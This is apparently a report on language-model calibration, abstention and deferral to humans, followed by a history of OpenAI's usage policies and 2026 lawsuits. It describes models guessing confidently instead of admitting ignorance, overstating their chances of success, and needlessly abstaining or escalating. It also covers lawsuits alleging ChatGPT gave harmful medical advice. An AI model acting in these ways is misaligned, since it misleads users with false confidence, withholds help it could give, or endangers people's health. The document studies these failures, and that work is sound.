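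The reasoning models in AbstentionBench often expressed doubt while working and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) examined this behaviour in five small open-weight models, using mathematics problems altered to make them unsolvable. One problem asks for the value of an expression containing the symbol ⊗ without saying what ⊗ does. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they did so in only 17% to 54% of cases. In the rest, they either invented the missing detail or repeated the same reasoning until they reached their output limit.

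Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model correctly answered "I don't know" at some point. It could also often explain what was wrong with the problem, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had asked it why the problem was unanswerable.

They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside each model as it worked. By the end of the reasoning, most probes could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy. So the relevant information was present in the model, even when its answer didn't reflect it. This doesn't quite justify the word "knowingly" in the title, because a probe can pick up a pattern that doesn't affect the model's answer, including traces of how someone altered the problem.

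The practical result is more convincing. Liu and colleagues monitored these internal signals and prompted the model to abstain when the signals indicated that a problem was unanswerable. Abstention rose to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on answerable problems changed by less than three points. A developer could build this into a product, but customers who can't access the signals would have to rely on instructions.

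### Results from 2026

Newer models are better calibrated on some tests. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are grouped by confidence. Among Claude models, it fell from 0.169 for Sonnet 4 to 0.069 for Opus 4.6. The error did not fall with every release. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.110, and the later Opus 4.5 scored 0.141. GPT-5, which is older than Opus 4.6, had already scored 0.067, so Claude may have been catching up. A human tester had the lowest error.

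*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most of the models tested in June were overconfident, by as much as 29 points. Models released in July 2026 were better at detecting the portraits. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

But good calibration on one task doesn't carry over to others. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents on questions about documents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more, much as the chatbots in the psychiatric triage study rated nearly everything "high". Fable 5's ratings varied more, so they can at least be used to distinguish between its answers.

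The largest forecasting failure was in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures from geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. They removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's average forecast was 62%, or about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Its forecasts would have been more accurate, measured by average squared error, if it had said 50% for every problem.

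Part of this overconfidence comes from how the model chose the problems. If its estimates contain random errors, a list of problems it rates above 50% will include many that it happened to overrate. This effect can hardly explain a gap of 51 points, though, and the model had nearly three weeks of attempts. Khaitan and colleagues report that it repeatedly mistook a plausible approach to a proof for a proof.

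Even so, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.71. Of the 17 problems that the model rated at 75% or more, it solved four (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the problems the model rated highest, without relying on its percentages. Solving nine open conjectures is a remarkable result, so even an extremely capable model can be badly wrong about its chances of success.

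These apparently inconsistent results fit a simple pattern in which stated confidence changes less than the difficulty of the task. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) saw this in *Blind Spots* when they asked three models to forecast their success on two sets of computer tasks. Every model lowered its forecasts on the harder set, but by less than its success rate fell. A model can therefore seem well calibrated on tasks where it usually succeeds and be very overconfident on tasks where it usually fails, which are the tasks where a warning is most useful.

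Suvarna and colleagues also found that the large model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 to 15 points, while two small models were overconfident by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A deployer who switches to a smaller model to save money may therefore find that it fails more often and is worse at predicting its failures.

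Overconfidence persists in the latest models. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) asked models to judge whether text contained hallucinations. GPT-6 Luna was overconfident by 18 points and GPT-6 Sol by 16, more than the specialised models in the comparison. Confidence always helped predict whether a judgement was correct, but only moderately well.

### Making use of an unreliable number

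Stated confidence can still be useful if a deployer checks it against results. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) proposes grouping a model's answers by confidence and having people check a sample from each group. The sample shows how often answers in that group are right, regardless of the percentage the model gave. All eight models in one of the paper's tests were overconfident on average, from 10 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60 for the worst model, so the correction can be large. The same records could help a deployer decide which cases to pass to a person.

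The correction is valid only for the kind of task the deployer checked. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* found that calibration depended more on the dataset than on the model. On one type of hallucination, GPT-6 Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 55% to 95%. A deployer who had checked it only on the other types would have trusted it far too much on this one.

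## Systems that hand uncertain cases to a person

A deployer who knows how often a model is right at each level of confidence can set a confidence threshold above which the system answers. Otherwise, the system defers, passing the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles itself, and risk is the error rate among those cases.

Suppose a model would get 100 of 1,000 queries wrong if it answered them all. Instead, it answers the 700 in which it has the most confidence (70% coverage) and passes the other 300 to staff. If it gets 3% of the 700 wrong (3% risk), 21 errors remain, and careful staff can remove the other 79. If its confidence were uninformative, the 700 would in effect be a random selection with about 70 errors, and staff would remove only about 30 for the same work. The difference of about 49 errors depends on how well the model's confidence separates right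 answers from wrong ones. This ability, called discrimination, varied widely in the experiments above.

### From stated confidence to a certified threshold

Shen (2026) tested a complete system of this kind in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, using eleven open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers. The multiple-choice questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions.

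The system first asks the model for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The raw scores were almost useless because the median was between 80 and 100 for every model on both tests, including models that did no better than chance.

The next step recalibrates the scores on 200 questions with known answers, which Shen kept separate from the final test. If $c$ is the stated confidence as a fraction, the corrected confidence is

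$$\hat{c} = \sigma\big(a \ln\tfrac{c}{1-c} + b\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the result back into a probability. The data determine $a$, which stretches or shrinks the differences between scores, and $b$, which moves them all up or down. A simpler correction without $b$ can never bring a score from above 50% to below it, so it can't repair a model that claims 90% and is right a quarter of the time. For the small model Gemma3-1B on ARC, the calibration error fell from 0.687 to 0.262 with the simpler correction and to 0.030 with the full one.

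Recalibration doesn't change the order of the confidence scores, so it can't help the system pick out the errors. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of the ARC questions right, but its confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.509).

The system then looks for the lowest threshold that keeps risk within a set limit, because the lowest one gives the most coverage. A low error rate on 200 questions may be luck, so Shen adds a certificate. Suppose the model answers $n$ of the calibration questions at some threshold and gets $k$ wrong, and the deployer is choosing among $m$ thresholds. The certificate uses the error rate $r$ at which so few errors would be very unlikely:

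$$\Pr[\text{at most } k \text{ errors in } n \text{ answers}] = \frac{0.05}{m}.$$

If $r$ is within the limit, the deployer can be 95% confident that the true risk is too. Dividing by $m$ allows for the chance that one of many thresholds looks good by accident. With 20 thresholds and a limit of 10%, a model can make at most 8 errors and stay within the limit if it answers all 200 questions, or at most 2 if it answers only 100.

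Few models passed. With a limit of 20%, Shen's procedure certified three of the 22 combinations of model and test:

| Model and test | Coverage | Errors among answered cases | Errors without deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

On ARC, both models were accurate enough that handing uncertain cases to people made little difference. On TruthfulQA, the model would hand 564 of every 1,000 questions to people and get about 62 of the remaining 436 wrong. If the 564 were chosen at random instead of by the model's confidence, it would get about 94 wrong, only 32 more.

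No combination passed with a limit of 10%. Shen considers such refusals useful because they show the deployer that the model shouldn't act alone. That is the right default for high-stakes uses, but a refusal can also mean that the sample was too small. Qwen2.5-14B had a true error rate below 10% on ARC, and a few thousand calibration questions would probably have been enough to certify it.

In one TruthfulQA case, Qwen2.5-14B gave a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence with 90% confidence. Recalibration lowered its confidence to 69.6%, just below the 70.2% threshold, so the system deferred.

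### When the guarantee lapses

The certificate assumes that future cases come from the same source as the calibration questions, and in the same mix. Shen broke this assumption by choosing thresholds on ARC and using them on TruthfulQA. All five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama3.1-8B got about half of its answers wrong.

Smaller changes in the mix of questions can also raise a system's error rate. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gets 1% of its answers about opening hours wrong and 20% of its answers about medicines. If medicines make up a tenth of the questions it answers, its overall error rate is 2.9%. If their share rises to 30%, the rate is 6.7%, although the chatbot has become no worse at either kind of question. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), Salem, Pontes and colleagues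 found that mild changes in the mix made a standard method exceed its error limit in up to 47% of trials.

Even when the mix is stable, an average of 2.9% does not protect the customers asking about medicines. Salem and colleagues propose applying the limit to each group separately, which protects people better but can leave the system answering few questions. On a harder benchmark, every model they tested except Llama abstained on all the questions.

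The calibration questions can also be faulty. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started with, the correct option always came first, so a program that always chose the first option would have scored 100% and earned a certificate. After Shen shuffled the options, it would have scored 24.8%. A deployer should therefore keep checking a sample of the answered cases after launch, since a rise in confident errors wouldn't show up in the deferred ones.

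### Why models guess

Systems would need less machinery for handing uncertain cases to a person if models answered "I don't know" at the right moments. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers' tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess at a stranger's birthday then has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining has none. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, which tends to favor guessing.

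OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two models on a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

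Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model with probability $p$ of being right, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 at $t = 0.75$ and 9 at $t = 0.9$. This is the threshold rule with $B = 1$, $A = 0$ and the penalty as $C$. With a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers would have scored −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini's −51, which reverses the ranking.

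The same researchers tried this on four leading models of late 2025. The models abstained more as the target rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*).

Some public rankings now penalise errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and doesn't penalise refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly and declined to answer about 9%. When it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. If each wrong answer subtracted nine points instead of one, the same answers would score −29, though the model might abstain more if the prompt stated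 that penalty. When two Gemini 4 models lacked the right answer, they gave a wrong one only 4% of the time, so even current models differ considerably in how often they guess.

### Setting the threshold outside the model

Stating the stakes in the prompt may not be enough to control when a model abstains. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave the rule from Kalai and colleagues to twelve versions of small open models. At a target of 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models' abstention depended on the wording rather than the stakes. A deployer who saw only the 91% figure could easily conclude that the models were following the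 rule.

The models seem to have trouble acting on their estimates rather than making them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that as penalties rose, stated confidence stayed about the same and still ranked answers usefully, but the models didn't act on it. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment with work contracts, the models did act on their estimates, perhaps because they wrote each one just before choosing.

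A model can also have a confidence threshold for answering that nobody set. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o, without any instruction about a threshold, became more likely to abstain than to answer when its confidence fell below about 77%. That threshold might be acceptable for a quiz, but it is far too low for questions about drug doses.

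In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a separate program to decide when the model should abstain. They first train the model only to answer correctly, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The program then estimates the chance that each answer is right and withholds those below a threshold. In their main version, the program is a probe, like those of Liu and colleagues. The deployer can change coverage by moving the threshold, without retraining anything.

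The usual alternative is to train the model to abstain, for example by scoring "I don't know" as 0 and an error as −1. To compare the two approaches fairly, Zhang and colleagues held coverage, the share of questions answered, equal. Otherwise, a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right looks more reliable than one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, though the second might do as well on the 5% it is most confident about.

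At equal coverage, their method's average risk was 1.5 points lower than that of the best of three abstention-trained rivals, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than the other two. They also found that abstention training helped mainly by improving the answers. About 84% of the questions the best rival abstained on were ones the original model had got wrong, and a good external estimator did just as well.

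The 1.5-point gain is small, and the method beat that rival in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Control over coverage is the better reason to use it, because a hospital and a trivia app could share one model and set different thresholds. But the tests covered only three open models and short factual questions, and customers of closed models can't install a probe. An external threshold also depends on the quality of its calibration data. When Moon calibrated a threshold on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it did worse than the simple "I abstain" line at a target of 0.75.

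### Models that ask for help at a loss

An agent may have to decide for itself whether to consult someone. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,291 multiple-choice questions. Seven open-weight models could either answer or ask an expert, and the prompt gave the expert's accuracy and the penalty for asking. A correct answer from either the model or the expert earned 1 point, and a wrong one earned 0. At the highest penalty, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer left the model with −0.5 points, less than the 0 it would have earned by answering wrongly on its own. The models still asked in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

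The quality of the help also had little effect on how often the models asked for it. When asking was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. In a wider test of 46 models, including some from the GPT-6 family, 16 asked for help more than half the time when the cost of asking was highest.

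Models sometimes asked for help too often, which may seem harmless in high-stakes work, but some also asked too rarely. When waiting carried no penalty, one of the seven asked for help on only 38% of the questions it was least sure of. A deployer therefore has no assurance that the right cases will reach a person.

The models could read and compare the numbers but were poor at combining them. In a task without quiz questions, they chose the better option 58.5% to 69.0% of the time when they had to work out the expected scores, and 83.4% to 99.7% of the time when the prompt supplied the scores. Supplying the scores isn't a simple fix, because doing so alongside real questions made the models' own answers less accurate.

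Results were better when a rule outside the model decided whether to consult the expert. You et al. used the rule "consult if the model's confidence is below the expert's accuracy minus the cost". In a separate task with eight models, it earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. A cruder rule, which used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question, did equally well. The gain therefore came from accounting for the expert's accuracy and the costs, and hardly at all from recognising hard questions.

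### The costs of deferring

Each needless refusal or deferral withholds a correct answer. When Moon made the small models answer everything, they were right on 35% to 61% of questions, so many of the abstentions behind the 91% were unnecessary. A needless abstention takes a little time from people who have a doctor or lawyer and may leave others with no help at all.

Deferral also takes staff time. At ten minutes each, the 300 deferred cases in the opening example take 50 hours. If a queue builds up, deferring a case becomes less valuable, and the threshold should fall. With $B = 10$ and $C = 90$, the threshold is 0.95 when a prompt human decision is worth 5. If delay makes that decision worth −10, the threshold drops to 0.80, and the system should answer more cases itself despite the extra errors. The deferred cases are also harder than average, since the model would have got 79 of the 300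 wrong. If staff get half of those 79 wrong too, about 60 errors remain instead of 21.

*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) measured needless escalations and missed risks in a simulated sales office, where its system handled 1,512 decisions about price quotes. Fixed rules sent 42.5% of the decisions to a manager, for instance when a discount exceeded the salesperson's authority. The system settled 38.0% automatically and passed 19.5% to the salesperson because a model was unsure.

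In the 869 decisions that no fixed rule covered, the system escalated to the manager unnecessarily 90 times. A manager who keeps receiving false alarms may start to approve cases without reading them, much as testers did with Anthropic's permission prompts. In 49 of the 869, a rise in costs the next day would push the profit margin below the company's minimum. The system sent 34 of these to the manager or the salesperson and missed 15. The model's uncertainty was useful, because the fixed rules alone would have missed all 49.

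No practical threshold catches an error that the model makes with full confidence, like the missed emergencies in the psychiatric triage study, because a threshold high enough to catch it would send nearly every case to a person. Fixed rules can catch such errors because they send every case of a certain kind to a person, however sure the model is. But the people writing the rules have to foresee which kinds are dangerous, and no rule covered any of those 49 quotes.

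## OpenAI's usage policies from 2021 to 2026

It is hard for a developer to write fixed rules for using a language model, because its customers use the same model for almost anything. OpenAI has tried since it first sold access to its models. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, include a changelog that goes back to February 2021. In the early years the company approved each application separately, but it now relies on general rules and on monitoring how people use its models.

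### Approval before launch

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive a reply. It accepted only selected customers and reviewed each application before it launched. OpenAI explained that year that reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how risky it was, who the users would be and how the developer would deal with misuse. They also asked how open-ended the application was, because an application that writes anything for anyone is especially easy to misuse.

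OpenAI counted an application as live once more than five people used it. According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a 2021 book for developers, OpenAI could immediately, and possibly permanently, cut off a developer who launched without approval.

OpenAI's 2021 guidelines listed uses that it almost always approved and uses that it disallowed. According to Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, the first group included an app that took its answers only from a file supplied by its developer. A rule quoted in the forum thread *Content Completer requirements library* disallowed any tool that let people generate more than about two sentences on a topic of their choice. One developer in the thread complained that another company, ShortlyAI, seemed to offer such a tool. OpenAI's standard answer to such complaints was that it might have approved the other product under older rules, or might be working with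 that company to improve the guidelines.

Reviewers had fairly little information. In its request form, OpenAI asked about the application's purpose, users and safeguards, such as content filters or a person who checks the output. It also asked for a video of at most two minutes per feature, showing what happened with at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. A reply in the thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?* told a developer that a high-level summary of the system should be enough. OpenAI usually answered within two business days.

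Even so, a reviewer could ask about things that are hard to find out later, such as whether a doctor would read the output before a patient did, and could refuse approval before anyone was harmed. But the reviewer couldn't learn the error rate from a two-minute video, or learn from a form how real users would behave. Someone who tested a medical chatbot with complete, well-written questions would have missed one of the main problems in the Oxford trial, where people left out symptoms. A review before launch also wouldn't catch a developer who stopped having a doctor check the output a month later.

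Reviewing applications probably placed a larger burden on developers than on OpenAI's staff, because developers had to build a product before they knew whether they could launch it. A two-sentence limit also shut out plenty of harmless products. OpenAI (2021) counted tens of thousands of developers on its platform when it ended the waiting list for access that November. If 30,000 of them each submitted one application and each review took an hour, about 17 people working 1,800 hours each could have handled them in a year. These numbers are guesses, except that the order of magnitude of the 30,000 comes from OpenAI's count.

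### Monitoring after launch

OpenAI also learned that it had partly guarded against the wrong misuses. It wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had concentrated on political disinformation, but then caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products. It had limited the length of outputs because it expected people to generate long misleading articles, but found in a pilot study that the limits had little effect on policy violations.

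That is decent evidence against relying only on rules written in advance. But it comes from a company that wanted to make things easier for its customers, and the article gives no estimate of how much harm the reviews had prevented.

On 25 October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval after they submitted an application, as long as they complied with its policies. On 9 November it dropped registration and announced that it would look for violations with automated and manual methods. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT, which writes at length on almost any topic. An outside developer who proposed such a product in 2021 would have run into the two-sentence limit. Reviewing applications also makes little sense for a general chatbot, because users decide what it is for with each message and there is no single declared use to approve.

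OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how monitoring works for GPT-5. A customer whose requests repeatedly exceed a threshold for suspicious activity gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the customer loses access to the model. OpenAI recommends that customers attach an identifier to each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of a whole company.

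Monitoring can find uses that nobody would declare on a form, and it lets harmless products launch without delay. It is much worse at finding unsuitable uses by well-meaning people. Suppose two apps send the model the same question about a patient's blood thinner. One shows the answer to a pharmacist, and the other shows it directly to the patient. OpenAI can't tell from the identical requests which app involves a professional. Monitoring may also miss a wrong answer, since recognising it takes the knowledge that the model lacked.

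Monitoring reduces users' privacy somewhat, because the company checks their questions about illnesses and legal troubles. It also tends to catch a bad product only after the first users have received its answers.

### From specific bans to general rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), published that February, combined the rules on uses with those on content. Customers could not offer tailored legal or financial advice unless a qualified person reviewed the information. A stricter medical rule barred people from using the models to tell someone whether they had a health condition or how to treat one, with no exception for professional review. Consumer products in medicine, law and finance also needed a disclaimer about AI and its limitations. These policies applied to all users, so on a literal reading they ruled out much of what people were already asking ChatGPT.

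In January 2024 OpenAI split its prohibitions into one list for everyone, one for developers using the API, and one for GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that people could share in an online store. The list for GPTs banned GPTs for "performing regulated activities", according to *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024). In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the lists with a single set of policies for all its products.

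A company can easily write general rules without foreseeing every dangerous product, but someone has to interpret them, and most of that now falls to deployers. They profit from going ahead, and OpenAI no longer checks their judgement in advance. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* warns developers that language models may not suit every use without significant modifications, and tells them to test a wide range of inputs.

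### The mistaken reports of a ban

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) that took effect on 29 October 2025 prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless someone holding that licence was suitably involved, and named law and medicine as examples. People on social media and some journalists concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering legal and medical questions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT From Giving Medical, Legal or Financial Advice* reported this as a new rule for the chatbot and cited the media outlet NEXTA.

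Reports that ChatGPT would stop giving medical and legal advice were wrong. It continued to answer medical and legal questions and would still draft a contract on request, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) pointed out. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, wrote that the terms contained no new change and that the model behaved as before. Even CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice* now includes OpenAI's denial.

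The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same despite online rumors* adds that older policies included similar rules without mentioning a licence. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) saved on 3 October contains the new text, so that text had already been public for weeks.

The mistake came from reading a contract term as a description of the software. ChatGPT's training and the filters around it determine whether it answers a question, and OpenAI can change the policy without changing either. But the policy's wording was confusing. If someone asked ChatGPT about a rash, it was unclear whether anyone had "provided" advice in breach of the policy, and if so, whether it was the user. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* interpreted the rule as applying to people who use the chatbot's advice on someone else.

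### The wording since November 2026

The current policy is clearer. It prohibits "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that requires a licence, again unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. OpenAI removed law and medicine as examples, so the clause covers any licensed profession. It also added that customers may not state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials. California has had a related rule for medicine since January 2026, according to *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note by the law firm Baker Donelson.

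OpenAI also broadened its clause on automation. In 2025 it prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. The 2026 version refers to "high-stakes actions", which include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The areas are much the same and include housing, employment, insurance, medicine and migration. The broader term suits agents, because an agent that submits a benefits application may not be making a decision in the ordinary sense, but the applicant can still lose the benefit if it makes a wrong entry.

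Read literally, the two clauses apply to some common uses as follows:

| Use | October 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking ChatGPT about your own illness or lease | Unclear | Not prohibited |
| Giving a neighbour licensed-type legal advice written by ChatGPT | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Selling an app that gives licensed-type medical advice with no doctor involved | Prohibited | Prohibited |
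| Having an agent submit visa applications that nobody reads first | Unclear | Prohibited |

The second row concerns only OpenAI's clause, since state law may still forbid the neighbour's helper from practising law. The phrase "requires a license" is also harder to apply than the table suggests, because states define the practice of law differently. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, says the definition is often just whatever lawyers do. An app could comply with the policy in one state and break it in another.

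The change helps people with questions about their own symptoms or lawsuits. They are not building a tool or offering one to others, so asking doesn't break the rule. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users still agree to rely on the output at their "sole risk", not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice, and to check it for accuracy, though a patient usually can't check a diagnosis.

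The clause on high-stakes actions has no exception for a person's own affairs either. If someone wants an agent to file their insurance appeal, a human apparently has to review it before it goes out. OpenAI doesn't say that the reviewer must be a professional, so the user could do it. Such a review may catch little, judging by Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts.

OpenAI has said little about why it changed either clause. The *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) says that the company "clarified" its requirements for high-stakes uses, alongside changes on children, model training and national security. It doesn't specifically mention the advice clause. "Clarified" seems to understate the move from decisions to actions, because a customer could reasonably have believed that the old wording allowed an agent to send routine forms without review.

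### Protection or a shift of liability

OpenAI says it updates its policies to avoid excessive restrictions and protect users better. Singhal defended letting ChatGPT discuss law and health, saying that it helps people understand information on both. On this account, the licensed-advice clause stops businesses from selling unsupervised advice while still letting individuals get explanations. The 2026 wording fits that purpose much better than the 2025 wording because it is aimed at people who build or offer advice products.

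In *OpenAI Tries to Shift Responsibility to Users*, Muldowney and Bender (2025) criticize the 2025 clause. They agree that nobody should use a chatbot for medical or legal advice, but they object to making users responsible, because companies design these products to imitate the language of doctors and lawyers. In their view, OpenAI wants protection from liability for terrible advice while it continues to earn money from people looking for advice.

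Several lawyers interpreted the policy similarly, but with less anger. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI meant to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. Davis thought the policy would make malpractice claims harder, since a client normally needs some kind of agreement in which the other side promised legal advice. Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel also called it a shift in liability, but doubted it would be enough in court. He said OpenAI might countersue a user who had broken its terms. He expected the policy to hurt mainly people without lawyers, who would keep using ChatGPT anyway.

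The threat of a countersuit has looked weaker since November 2026, at least against a person who asked only about their own case. But the *Terms of Use* still limit OpenAI's total liability, as far as the law allows, to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For someone who pays $20 a month, the limit is $240.

If courts enforced such a cap, a developer applying the threshold rule to its own losses would accept a less accurate model. Suppose a correct answer is worth $10, a wrong one costs the patient $10,000 and the alternative is worth nothing. The model should be right at least 99.9% of the time ($10{,}000/10{,}010$). A developer that counted only its own maximum loss of $240 would accept 96% ($240/250$), or about 40 errors per 1,000 answers instead of one. Damage to its reputation would raise the accuracy it required, and a court might refuse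 to apply the cap to a serious injury, but the gap is still wide enough to make the critics' concern reasonable.

For people who use ChatGPT itself, there is better support for reading the policy as a way to limit OpenAI's liability. OpenAI said the October 2025 policy did not change how the model behaved, so the policy can't have made its answers safer. Ten weeks later the company launched ChatGPT Health, inviting questions that, under its own terms, users should not rely on ChatGPT to answer. A start-up that used the same model to give advice that normally requires a license would have to involve a licensed professional, but OpenAI does not, because the clause binds only its customers.

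The argument that the policy protects users is stronger for products that other companies build. OpenAI can use the policy to keep a reckless product off the market, or at least cut off its access to the model, if it finds out about the product. A company that cares about its reputation may also hire a doctor or lawyer just to comply. The policy's effect depends on enforcement, and the changelog contains no figures for how often OpenAI has acted against unlicensed advice.

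### Lawsuits over unlicensed medical advice

In 2026 several plaintiffs took the question to court. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a life-threatening blockage in an artery of the lungs. He also argues that the chatbot went beyond giving information and practised medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026).

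David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old Washington man, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He entered hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026).

In the third case, the parents of Bowen Wan, a Chinese national with epilepsy who died, sued in a California state court on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to stop taking the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They say she reduced her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy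 Drug* (2026) noted the next day that no court had tested the claim that this contributed to her death. The claims in the other two suits are also unproven.

OpenAI replied to Winters that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it in place of medical care. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in the statement, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice*, that people commonly look up health information online and that AI can help them find clearer answers. He argued that blaming chatbots alone could keep people from useful tools. Winters wants damages and stronger safeguards on medical advice.

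Whether software can practise a profession is an old legal question, and the answers have mostly favoured the publisher or the software company. Bloomberg Government recounts that a non-lawyer was convicted in 1967 over a best-selling book on estate planning, but the conviction was overturned after a free-speech challenge. In 2014 South Carolina's highest court found that LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents, was not practising law when it helped customers fill in forms with their own information. A schedule for stopping one patient's medication is harder to compare to a book or a form because, if Wan's parents are right, she supplied the facts and ChatGPT worked out the treatment.

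OpenAI's documents could help either side. The company can argue that users accepted the risk and agreed not to substitute ChatGPT for a professional. The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI knew some tailored advice requires a licence, because it told its customers so, yet it still offered a chatbot that gave such advice with no professional involved. The February 2023 policy would have prohibited a customer from building an app to do what Wan's parents describe, even with a doctor checking it.

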